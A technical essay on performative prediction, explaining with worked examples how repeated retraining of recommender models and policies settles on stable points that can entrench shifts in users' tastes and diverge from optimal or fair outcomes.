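# How repeated retraining can settle on a system that keeps its users changed

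## How repeated retraining reaches a fixed point

Performative prediction is learning in which the deployed model changes the data that its operator later uses to judge and retrain it. Recommender systems are the standard example. A video platform trains a model to predict which videos a visitor will watch, shows the visitor the likeliest ones, records what they watch, and trains the next model on that record. But the visitor watched those videos partly because the platform showed them, and over months their tastes or opinions may change too. So each new model is trained on the behavior of people whom the previous model has already influenced.

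Repeated retraining can reach a fixed point, where the operator retrains and gets the same model back. By then the users may have changed a good deal, and a model that fits them as they are now may keep them that way.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in the 1950s that a published forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it continuously. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates Simon's argument with a graph of the outcome against the forecast, both between 0 and 1. Any unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it brings about. A fixed point of retraining is the same kind of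 point, but for a whole predictive model instead of a single number.

### The framework

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) puts the idea in machine-learning terms. A model is a vector of parameters θ. On the video platform, it uses a viewer's history and a video's description to predict the chance that the viewer will watch. A data point z pairs those features with what the viewer did, and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how far off the prediction was. Standard supervised learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. The paper replaces that distribution with a distribution map D, which gives, for each model θ, the distribution D(θ) of data that results from deploying it. D(θ) can change because viewers click on videos due to their placement, because their tastes drift or because they leave the platform, and the map doesn't distinguish between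 these causes. The operator doesn't know the map and can only deploy a model and observe the resulting data.

Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from D. The performative risk of a model is the loss it suffers on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Repeated retraining means fitting a new model to the data produced under the current one, deploying it, and doing so again:

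θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model beats it on the data it itself brings about, so that retraining returns it:

θₛ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models:

θₒ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ))

The last two formulas differ only in the argument of D. To test for stability, the operator keeps the data fixed as they are under the current model and checks whether another model would fit them better. To test for optimality, the operator evaluates each candidate model on the data that would result from using it, so its score also reflects how it changes people.

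A small example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the model retraining settles on can differ from the optimal one. The original concerns a biased coin. In a version recast for the platform, x is +1 for fans of some genre and −1 for everyone else, and a viewer watches a video of that genre with probability 1/2 + μx + εθx. Here μ is viewers' existing taste, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences what they watch. The model predicts 1/2 + θx, and the loss is the squared error. Retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ, which settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

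With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a platform that starts from θ = 0 refits to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and settles near 0.143. Fans who would have watched 60% of the time without any pull now watch 64% of the time. The settled model's predictions are exactly right on average, but they also caused the extra four points. The optimal model, which is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes the platform's loss, sits at 0.25. It predicts 75% for fans, who then watch 67.5% of the time. That error adds to the loss, but the exaggerated prediction also widens the gap between fans and non-fans, which makes each viewer easier to predict, and the total loss is slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230).

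Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how an operator can test whether a deployed model is stable: collect data under current conditions, fit the best model to them, and check whether the deployed model does as well. There is no such test for optimality, because current data generally do not show how any other model would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers an apt metaphor for stable points, since nothing the operator sees there contradicts the model.

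### When retraining converges

The classical theorem, also from Perdomo and colleagues, rests on three constants. The loss must be strongly convex with constant γ, which means that as a function of θ it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ. It must be smooth with constant β: if a data point moves by some distance, the gradient of the loss moves by at most β times that distance. And the distribution map must have a sensitivity ε,

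W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work (mass times distance) needed to reshape one distribution into the other. A small ε means that similar models leave the population in similar shape. If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model, from any starting point.

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining returns after θ is deployed. For any two models θ and φ, the proof compares the distance between G(θ) and G(φ) with the distance between θ and φ.

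1. On the data from D(φ), the model G(φ) is the best fit, so the gradient of the average loss is zero there (leaving aside the case where it sits on the edge of the allowed range).
2. Now swap in the data from D(θ). They lie within ε‖θ − φ‖ of the old data, and each unit of that distance shifts the gradient by at most β. The gradient at G(φ) is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
3. Under strong convexity, a point at distance r from the minimum has a gradient of at least γr. The minimum on the new data is G(θ), so γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

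Dividing by γ gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

The ratio εβ/γ is now called ρ. When ρ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one fixed point. After k rounds, a model's distance from that point is at most ρᵏ times what it was at the start. With ρ = 1/2, ten rounds cut the distance at least a thousandfold.

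Because retraining converges from any starting point, the performatively stable model is also dynamically stable, i.e. the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Performative stability alone doesn't guarantee this, as another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Let θ range from −1 to 1, let the outcome be y = εθ, and let the loss be βyθ, which is linear in θ and so has no curvature. The model θ = 0 is performatively stable because it makes every outcome 0, and then all models have the same loss. But retraining from any other point jumps to one end of the range, then to the other, and never stops. Retraining can fail in a similar way without the smoothness assumption, or if ε reaches γ/β.

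The theorem covers fewer practical cases than one would like. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that squared loss and log loss, the two most common losses in machine learning, lack the required strong convexity unless the operator adds a regularizer, a penalty on the parameters that supplies curvature. (The coin example meets the requirement without one because its single feature is always +1 or −1.) The bound on sensitivity is a more serious restriction, since it limits the result to populations that respond weakly and without jumps. Milder conditions are enough to guarantee that a stable model exists, though not that retraining will find it: a convex, continuous loss, a bounded range of models, and any finite ε.

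### When no single model is stable

If the population's response to a model jumps abruptly, retraining may have no fixed point to reach. Perdomo and colleagues give a numerical example, illustrated here with the video platform. The model is one number θ between 0 and 1, the predicted chance that people will watch a certain video. If θ is 1/2 or more, the platform promotes the video, viewers find it tiresome, and nobody watches (outcome 0). If θ is below 1/2, the video stays obscure and the few who find it all watch (outcome 1). With squared loss, retraining sets θ equal to the latest outcome. Promoting the video therefore leads to θ = 0, so the platform stops promoting it. Everyone who finds it then watches, θ becomes 1, and the cycle repeats forever. There is no fixed point because no θ equals the outcome it causes. The optimal model is θ = 1/2, but retraining leads away from it.

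Such jumps arise wherever someone acts on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff. A front page with limited slots presumably produces similar jumps.

When users' responses have no jumps, a stable model exists, but strong responses can make it hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding one is PPAD-complete once ρ exceeds 1 by a margin that shrinks as the required precision increases. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method; computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is the best-known example. The problem remains this hard even in about the simplest setting, with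 a quadratic loss and a population that responds linearly. Regularizing more strongly raises γ and can bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can destroy the equilibria worth finding.

Farina and Perdomo sidestep the obstacle by letting the platform randomize. For each viewer it draws a model θ from a mixture, and the viewer responds to that particular model. The mixture is stable if no single fixed model θ′ would have had a lower loss on the pooled data:

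E[Risk(θ, D(θ))] ≤ E[Risk(θ′, D(θ))] for every θ′

with E the average over models drawn from the mixture. Such mixtures turn out to be easy to come by. A no-regret algorithm is an online learning method whose total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight by an amount, the regret, that grows more slowly than T. These methods keep their guarantee even if an adversary picks each round's data after seeing the current model. A population that reacts to the model is just a special case of that adversary. So take the models θ₁ to θ_T that the algorithm deployed and mix them in equal parts. On the data points that actually came in, the mixture is within regret/T of the best fixed model, by definition of regret. Each data point is a fresh draw from the distribution that its model induced, so the gap between observed and expected losses averages out to zero. The mixture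 is therefore stable up to regret/T, and no step of the proof assumed anything about D.

Ordinary gradient descent qualifies when the loss is convex, with an error that falls as 1/√T. Retraining also qualifies if each new model trains on all past data and the loss is strongly convex. In the zero-one example, a platform that begins by promoting the video and retrains on its whole history fits 0, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, and approaches 1/2, which is also optimal in this example. A platform that kept only the latest data would keep alternating between 0 and 1. An even mixture of those two models is not stable, because each is wrong every time, for a loss of 1, while a constant 1/2 would have had a loss of 1/4. The guarantee applies to the mixture of all the deployed models, not to the last one deployed.

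The first version of the result needs many deployments, which are a platform's scarcest resource. In a follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) imagine a large social media company that gathers hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a convex loss, they reduce the number of deployments to roughly d log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters and τ the tolerated error; earlier methods needed a number polynomial in 1/τ. If ρ is at most 1, the operator can average the mixture's parameters to get a single stable model. This is a large theoretical gain, but for a recommender with millions of parameters, a number of deployments proportional to d is still far more than a few dozen a year. The bound also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have.

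Farina and Perdomo conclude from the mixture theorem that common learning algorithms "prevent runaway feedback loops". They mean the loop in which an operator deploys a model, notices that the data have shifted, refits, redeploys, and so on without end. The mathematics doesn't support a wider reading. At a stable mixture, the operator gains nothing by switching to another fixed model, because none would have done better on the data that arrived.

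The theorem does not determine where the users end up, because it holds for every distribution map, including maps in which deployment leaves viewers unchanged and maps in which it turns them all into devotees of a single genre. The same paper extends the theorem to populations that respond to the entire history of deployed models. There the data may never settle, so the definition of a stable sequence refers only to average loss. Viewers could drift for as long as the platform runs and the sequence would still count as stable, provided that no fixed model would have predicted the drifting viewers better. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions need not minimize performative risk and in the worst cases maximize it.

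### Policies, and users who change slowly

A model that predicts clicks treats each recommendation as a separate event. Many recommenders and chatbots instead choose sequences of actions to increase later reward, which is the problem reinforcement learning addresses. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) describes recommendation in these terms. The state is the current user together with their history on the platform, the action is the item shown, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition is the effect of the recommendation on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state.

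In that picture a recommendation can already change a user, through the transitions. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, add a second layer, in which the transition and reward rules themselves depend on the policy in force. Viewers who have lived with an aggressive autoplay policy may come to react differently to every video. Let V(π, M(π′)) be the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, that policy π earns in the environment M(π′) that policy π′ induces. The two solution concepts carry over directly:

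πₛ = the π that maximizes V(π, M(πₛ)) (stable)

πₒ = the π that maximizes V(π, M(π)) (optimal)

A stable policy is thus the best one for the environment it creates, but a different policy can earn more in the environment that it creates. Mandal and colleagues show this with an example that has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, then a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ. Always playing b is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Playing a with probability 1/4 raises what b pays and earns 1/2 + ε/8 per step, much as a platform might keep its comedies fresh by showing an occasional documentary. Retraining then returns to always playing b, because b pays more than a in the environment this mix creates.

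Proving that retraining converges is harder here, and regularization does most of the work. The total reward is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there (its occupancy measure). The best policy of a linear problem sits at a corner of the feasible set, and a slight change in the environment can send it to a different corner. Jumps like that are fatal to a contraction argument. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, λ/2 times the squared length of the occupancy measure, which gives the objective the curvature that γ supplied before. The feasible set itself also shifts as the transitions change, so they run the contraction through the dual of the optimization problem. Retraining then converges to a policy that is stable for the penalized objective if

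λ > 12 n^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5nε_p) / (1 − c)⁴

where n is the number of states, c the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p the sensitivities of rewards and transitions. These constants are severe. Ten states and a discount factor of 0.9 already require λ to exceed nearly four million times (2ε_r + 50ε_p). The theorem then speaks to populations that hardly react, or else to policies that the penalty has flattened toward spreading their choices evenly. For the original, unpenalized objective, the settled policy is only approximately stable, with an error that shrinks as the sensitivities do.

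This condition is sufficient but may well be stricter than necessary, though simulations show that convergence does require some condition. Mandal and colleagues ran a grid world in which one agent retrains and others respond to its policy. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the others responded very sharply to small differences. With a gentler response, it converged only once λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ grew. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier work in this line reaches only stable policies, which can remain a fixed distance short of optimal. They give the first polynomial-time method for finding the optimal policy, which also requires the regularizer to outweigh the environment's response.

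All of this lets the population respond at once and in full, which people rarely do. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, observe that different groups learn about a new model and adapt to it at different rates, so that the data can keep shifting while the model stays the same. In their simplest dynamic the data in each round are a blend,

Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ)

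With α = 0.1, a model kept in place for ten rounds has had about 65% of its eventual effect. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this gradual change as a decision process in which the state is the current data distribution and the actions are the models the platform could deploy. A stable point is then a model paired with the distribution at which that model holds the population.

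*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) does the same for policies, with users of a recommender or chatbot as its example. Each round's environment depends on the deployed policy and on the previous round's environment. If the dependence on the past is weak enough, the environment approaches a limit when the operator keeps one policy in place. A policy is stable if it is the best one for the limit it leads to. It fits users as they are once they have finished adapting, whatever they were like when they arrived. An operator who retrains every round is always fitting a policy to users who are still changing. Keeping each policy for several rounds before retraining gives them time to adapt. When the environment depends only weakly on the current policy, this can also reduce the regularization needed for the proof. Rank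 and colleagues also propose a variant that trains on the data from all of those rounds together, and it converged significantly faster in their simulations.

Rank and colleagues assume that the environment a policy eventually produces does not depend on the one in which it began. The original framework makes the stronger assumption that the same model always induces the same data. Under either assumption, restoring the old system eventually brings back the old population. In these models, an induced shift, meaning a change in users that the system caused, therefore lasts only because a system trained on the shifted users keeps producing it, which is what entrenchment means. The convergence proofs assume that tastes and beliefs revert in this way, but whether real ones do so as readily is an empirical question.

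## Why a stable model can be a bad one

In the coin example, the stable model did only slightly worse than the optimal one, but the gap can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of all available models, even when the convergence theorem guarantees that retraining will reach it.

### Retraining toward the worst model

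The proof consists of one example. The model is a number θ, and deploying it makes every data point equal to εθ. The loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

On the video platform, θ could be how far the recommendations lean toward comedies (positive) or documentaries (negative), and z how far the viewers lean. Viewers follow the platform, but only by a fraction ε. The first term of the loss rewards a lean that viewers share, and the second penalizes strong leans in either direction. Putting z = εθ into the loss gives the performative risk:

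PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

Let γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −2 to 2. Then the risk is PR(θ) = −0.25θ². The best models are θ = −2 and θ = 2, each with a risk of −1, and the worst is θ = 0, with a risk of 0.

Suppose the platform starts at θ = 2, one of the two optima, where viewers lean 1.5. The loss on those data is −1.5θ + θ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1.5, so the operator deploys that value and expects the loss to fall from −1 to −1.125. But after deployment viewers lean only 1.125, and the loss rises to −0.5625. The operator keeps retraining, and each round multiplies θ by 0.75.

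| Retraining | θ | Loss the operator expects | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 2 | | −1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.125 | −0.563 |
| 2 | 1.125 | −0.633 | −0.316 |
| 3 | 0.844 | −0.356 | −0.178 |

After ten rounds, θ is 0.11 and the risk is −0.003, nearly the worst possible. Each refit was the best model for the data it was trained on, but the operator mistakenly treated the viewers' lean as given each time, when it depended on the platform's lean.

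The convergence theorem applies here, since ε = 0.75 is below γ/β = 1. The unique stable model is also dynamically stable, which makes things worse because retraining moves the platform toward the worst model from any starting point, including the optimum. The stable model, θ = 0, is the best model when ε is below γ/(2β), here 0.5, and the worst when ε is above it. So when ρ = εβ/γ lies between 1/2 and 1, retraining is certain to converge, and in this example it converges to the maximum of the performative risk. The gap between the stable model and the optimum depends only on how wide a range of models is available. If θ could run from −20 to 20, the stable model would be worse than the optimum by 100.

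Perdomo and colleagues had proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. In this example L is 2, so the bound is 3. No available model is more than 2 away from θ = 0, so the bound rules out none of them.

Miller and colleagues also showed that the halved threshold applies more generally. The performative risk is convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), provided that the data produced by deploying a blend of two models never cause a higher loss than the same blend of the two models' data. This condition is called mixture dominance. When the risk is convex, an operator who measures the loss after each deployment can reach the optimum by adjusting the model in small steps that lower the loss. Above the threshold, convexity is not guaranteed in general, although for some common kinds of data shift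 the risk can stay convex however strongly people respond.

"Worst" in this example means worst by the platform's own loss. The viewers at θ = 0 lean neither way, and someone who wanted the platform to leave viewers' tastes alone might choose that model. We need a different example to show how a stable model can look successful to the platform while serving users poorly by their original tastes.

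### A recommender with two genres

The following recommender is hypothetical and comes from no published study. A platform shows items from two genres, A and B. The user likes an item of genre A with probability x and an item of genre B with probability 1 − x, and clicks on whatever they like. At the start x is 0.4, so the user mildly prefers B. If a share θ of the recommendations is A, the user's taste becomes

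x(θ) = 0.2 + 0.5θ

At each retraining, the platform measures the current taste and picks the θ that gets the most clicks from it:

click rate = θx + (1 − θ)(1 − x)

For a fixed x, this is a straight line in θ, so the best choice is all A if x is above 1/2 and all B if x is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every mix does equally well.

| Recommendations | Resulting taste for A | Click rate | Match with starting taste |
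|---|---|---|---|
| All A (θ = 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 60% A (θ = 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| All B (θ = 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

All three are performatively stable. Showing only A raises the taste for A to 0.7, and for a user with that taste, showing only A is the best choice. Showing only B lowers it to 0.2, and then only B is best. (The convergence theorem, with its single stable point, doesn't apply because a straight-line loss has no curvature.)

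The all-A platform does well by its own metrics. Its click rate is 0.7, while the best it could have achieved with the user's starting taste was 0.6, by showing only B. Its model also correctly predicts click rates of 70% for A and 30% for B. Yet its recommendations match the user's starting taste only 0.4 of the time, less than any other mix would, and showing only B would give the platform a higher click rate of 0.8. Showing only B isn't neutral either, since it moves the user's taste for A from 0.4 to 0.2, and that shift accounts for a quarter of the resulting click rate. How much this matters for the user's welfare depends on whether one judges by their original taste or their current one.

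The 60% mix is performatively stable but not dynamically stable. It leaves the user exactly indifferent, so no other mix would get more clicks from that user, which is all that performative stability requires. But if the share of A rises to 61%, the taste becomes 0.505 and retraining jumps to all A. If the share falls to 59%, retraining jumps to all B. A real platform estimates taste from a finite sample of clicks, so chance alone would soon move it off 60%. The 60% mix matters because it divides the starting mixes that lead to all A from those that lead to all B.

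### Two causes of entrenchment

A platform can keep showing only A because it never tries B, or because showing A has made users prefer A. The two cases look alike from outside, but showing some items that the model does not rate highest in order to learn about them, which is called exploration, corrects only the first.

To isolate the first cause, suppose that tastes never change and x stays at 0.4. The platform launches with only A because an early estimate wrongly put B's click rate at 30%. It records a 40% click rate for A, so it keeps showing A and collects no data that could correct the estimate for B. A little exploration can correct it. If 500 of the next 10,000 recommendations are B, about 300 of them get clicks where the model predicted 150, and the next retraining switches to B.

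If tastes respond again and the all-A platform shows B a fraction e of the time, the user's taste for A is 0.7 − 0.5e, which stays above 1/2 as long as e is below 40%. With 10% exploration, the platform learns that the user likes 65% of A items and 35% of B items. These data are accurate, and they favor A. The experiment also lowers the overall click rate from 0.7 to 0.62, which gives the operator a reason to stop it. Above 40%, retraining does switch to B, but by then showing so much B has itself pulled the user's taste for A below 1/2.

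An operator could also judge each mix by its click rate after users have adjusted to it, which is θ² − 1.1θ + 0.8, where θ is the share of A. Moving from 100% A to 95% lowers this rate from 0.7 to about 0.66, and it keeps falling until the share of A reaches 55%. It exceeds 0.7 again only when A makes up less than 10% of recommendations. A cautious operator who changes the mix five points at a time would therefore turn back after the first step. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the general point that when the performative risk is not convex, finding the optimum requires global exploration, in which the operator deploys substantially different models and observes how the population responds to each. This is a much larger intervention than showing users a few unfamiliar items.

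The problem is even harder when tastes change slowly. Suppose they follow the blended dynamic of Brown, Hod and Kalemaj with α = 0.1, and the all-A platform switches to all B overnight. The click rate drops to 0.35 in the first round and takes 16 rounds to get back above 0.7. Anyone running an ordinary short test would have stopped long before then and concluded that users prefer A.

Under the second cause, the model has stopped changing but continues to influence users. Their taste for A stays at 0.7 only while the model keeps supplying A. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) identifies the same kind of point in a model of a system that advises a person. If the system constantly cultivates influence over the person, the level at which this balances out is performatively stable.

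The second cause can also affect more than tastes. *Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "performative lock-in" for a state in which a system looks optimal by metrics it created itself. In the paper's thought experiment, a system manages a city's traffic for throughput. The city builds its roads and sensors around throughput, residents come to think about travel in the same terms, and proposals for walking or cycling become hard even to express in the system's categories. Trying other routes would not undo that. However, the paper's simpler navigation example confuses stable points with optimal ones. It puts the stable point where the cost after deployment is lowest, which is the definition of a performatively optimal point. The paper's worry that someone with other goals would choose differently is fair, but it applies to optimal systems as much as to stable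 ones.

### How the starting model selects the resting point

Miller and colleagues and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner both compare stable models to echo chambers, where people feel reassured because they hear their own ideas repeated. The term usually describes users, but in both papers it is the operator who is in the echo chamber. At the all-A point both are inside, because the user sees only A and the platform sees only people who like A. At θ = 0 in the first example, the viewers have no lean to reinforce, so only the operator is misled.

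When there are several such chambers, the starting model can determine which one the system ends up in. The user in the two-genre example arrives with a taste of 0.4, so a platform that fits its first model to that user shows only B and stays there. To end up showing only A, it has to start with more than 60% A. A launch promotion for A or a first model trained on early adopters who happened to like A could cause that. Retraining on later users doesn't undo the effect of that start, because by then those users like A too.

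The set of starting points from which a system moves to a given resting point is that point's region of attraction. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study these regions with a one-number model θ that predicts the chance of some event, say that a person watches a new show. The loss is the squared error, and the actual chance depends on the prediction:

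p(θ) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − (θ − 1)²)) for θ between 0 and 1

The curve is S-shaped, with p(0) = 0 and p(1) = 1. If the platform predicts that nobody will watch, nobody does, and if it predicts that everyone will, everyone does. Retraining sets θ to the latest value of p. A platform that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.17, 0.11, 0.02 and then almost 0. One that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.38, 0.54, 0.76, 0.94 and on to 1. The divide is at about 0.23, where the prediction again equals the outcome, so this point too is performatively stable. It isn't dynamically stable, because the curve has a slope of roughly 2.2 there, so each retraining more than doubles a small deviation.

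Both end points have a performative risk of zero because both predictions are exactly right. Even a platform that found the performative optimum would therefore have no reason, based on its loss alone, to prefer a show that everyone watches to one that nobody watches. Which end point the platform reaches also depends on the learning method. Starting from 0.3, retraining leads to 1, while gradual descent on the performative risk leads to 0 because the risk peaks at about 0.40.

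Dong and colleagues estimate a region of attraction by treating the performative risk as a valley with a resting point at the bottom. They analyze small retraining steps, each of which combines a step downhill with a push caused by the operator ignoring the shift in the data. If the valley is curved enough and the push is weak enough, the system cannot leave the valley. For the valley around 0, this argument covers starting points up to 0.21, close to the true limit of 0.23. But the calculation needs the distribution map, which a real operator doesn't have, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions may be difficult to check in practice.

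An earlier version of the work, Dong and Ratliff's *Which Echo Chamber?* (2021), has a hiring example in which the effect of the starting model can't be seen in the final one. A company trains a classifier on past hires to decide whom to hire next. Applicants belong to one of two groups, and productivity is unrelated to group. The second group's share of applicants falls in the next round if it makes up less than 30% of hires, and rises, up to half the pool, if it makes up more. The simulation starts with the group at 30% of applicants and draws 100 applicants a round. After 300 rounds, the classifier does not use group membership, whether it began by favoring the second group or disfavoring it. But the group is still well represented among applicants if the classifier began by favoring it, and has dwindled if the classifier began by disfavoring it.

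An auditor who looked only at the two final classifiers would find both fair. The difference is in the applicant pool, and the fair classifier preserves it. It hires few people from a group that makes up little of the pool, which keeps discouraging the group from applying, so the shift in the pool outlasts the bias that caused it. Convergence results commonly assume that the same model eventually produces the same population whatever came before, and that assumption fails here. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists convergence to a "potentially unfair stable point" among the limitations of repeated retraining. However, the 30% tipping point is built into this simulation, so the example shows how this can happen but not how common it is.

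Some feedback loops settle on the same predictions wherever they start. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies the case where the average outcome for an item x is s(x) + b(x)f(x). Here f(x) is the prediction, b(x) is the strength of its influence, and s(x) is a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. Under squared loss, retraining sets the new prediction equal to this average. If the absolute value of b(x) stays below 1 by some margin, predictions converge to s(x)/(1 − b(x)) from any start. The new prediction is a straight-line function of the old one, without the S-shape that gave the previous example several resting points.

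Even then, the predictions that retraining settles on can be a poor guide to quality. Take two videos that people would watch for 10 and 6 minutes without the platform's influence, with b equal to 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second, perhaps because the second gains more from a prominent position. Retraining settles on predictions of 20 and 30 minutes, and viewers then watch for exactly that long. The weaker video ranks first, whatever model the platform started with. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can counteract strong feedback. A penalty of weight 1 changes the settled predictions to 6.7 and 5 minutes, which restores the order, but the platform then has to accept predictions well below the 13.3 and 10 minutes that people actually watch.

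## Engagement that rises because users are drawn toward what they are shown

In the two-genre example, the formula for x capped the user's taste for A at 0.7. In other models of recommendation, a user's liking for a genre can reinforce itself. Suppose that a viewer enjoys slightly more than half of the cooking videos they see on a platform, and that each one they enjoy makes them like the genre a little more. When the platform retrains, their clicks raise its scores for cooking videos, so it shows more of them, and the viewer has more chances to enjoy one. Clicks rise each time this cycle repeats. Part of the rise is what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, which lowers the loss by changing the data, as opposed to learning, which lowers it on the data as they are. An operator could easily mistake the whole rise for growing skill at finding what the viewer wants.

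### Interest that runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) gave an early mathematical description of this loop in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. They use "echo chamber" for interest that grows because the user keeps seeing the item, and "filter bubble" for the narrowing of what the system shows. To study the echo chamber alone, they imagine a platform that shows the same item forever and ask whether μ becomes extreme, or "degenerates".

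Interest degenerates weakly if it eventually strays past any limit. Apart from a continuity condition, this requires only that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. Weak degeneration can therefore occur even in someone whose interest is close to neutral nearly all the time. For example, suppose that after every showing, a person's interest falls halfway back to neutral and then shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. This meets the condition, because a rare run of large shifts will eventually carry their interest past any limit.

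Strong degeneracy means that interest goes to an extreme and stays there. To prove it, Jiang and colleagues also assume that each change in interest has a maximum size, and that each showing, on average, raises interest by at least a fixed amount when it is already high enough and lowers it by at least that amount when it is low enough. The theorem that matters for entrenchment therefore assumes that interest reinforces itself at the extremes.

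In their simulation, a platform picks 5 of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click moves μ by a step δ, and a showing without a click moves it by −δ, with δ drawn for each item from between −0.01 and 0.01. The platform learns by trial which items earn clicks, using either of two standard bandit algorithms. Under both, the five most strongly reinforced items quickly crowded out the rest. (The paper also states that interest in every item must run to an extreme. That can't be right for the items with a negative δ, about half of them, because a click on one of those lowers interest, much as boredom would.)

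With the largest possible step, an item that starts at μ = 1 takes about 500 showings to reach μ = 5, where the user clicks 99.3% of the time. Thousands more showings can push μ toward 50 with almost no visible change in the user's behavior.

A platform that knew the user's current interests exactly made those interests move toward extremes faster than one that had to learn them, and random recommendations had the slowest effect. Adding a little noise to the exact knowledge made the movement faster still, because it led the platform to items with stronger reinforcement. The best remedies in the simulations were continued exploration and a catalog that grows at least in proportion to time. With a fixed catalog, the platform has to keep showing at least one item again and again, without end. Jiang and colleagues also checked their theory against movie ratings from MovieLens, a public research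 dataset, but the result was inconclusive and depended on which measure they used as a stand-in for interest.

### Users who stay ahead of the model

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this model treats items as unrelated, so that a reaction to one comedy reveals nothing about the next. They use matrix factorization instead, a common technique that describes each item by a list of numbers x and each user by a list u of the same length. The item's score for that user is s = u·x. From the scores, the platform computes how likely the user is to like each item and how often to show it:

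predicted chance of liking = σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

chance of showing = e^(βs) divided by the sum of e^(βs) over all items

Under the second rule, called softmax, the platform shows almost only the top-scoring items when β is large, and shows all items about equally often when β is small.

The user's actual chance of liking an item differs from the prediction by an amount that depends on a drift function r(s) = K·s·e^(−s²), where K ≈ 2.33 keeps r between −1 and 1. For an item with a positive score,

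actual chance = σ(s) + γ(1 − σ(s))·r(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily the user is swayed. For a negative score, σ(s) replaces 1 − σ(s), and the drift lowers the chance. Drift is strongest at scores near 0.7 and fades for items about which the user already has a firm opinion. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.7, the model predicts that the user will like the item 67% of the time, and the true figure is 83%.

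After each recommendation, the platform adjusts u by a gradient step on the log loss. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the average step always makes u longer. Their proof uses eigenvalues, but a shorter argument gives the same result.

1. The gradient step moves u along x in proportion to the gap g between the actual and the predicted chance of liking.
2. The gap has the same sign as the score. Items the user likes therefore pull u toward themselves, and items the user dislikes push it away.
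3. Averaged over the items shown, the squared length of u grows by 2η times the average of g·s, plus the squared length of the step, where η is the learning rate. No g·s is negative, and at least one is positive unless every score is zero. If the items vary in every dimension, that happens only at u = 0.

The only fixed point is therefore u = 0, where the user likes everything half the time and the platform shows everything equally often. This point is performatively stable but not dynamically stable, since u moves further from zero from any other starting point. With a constant learning rate, u also grows without limit, because it could level off only at a length that the next step doesn't increase, and the only such length is zero.

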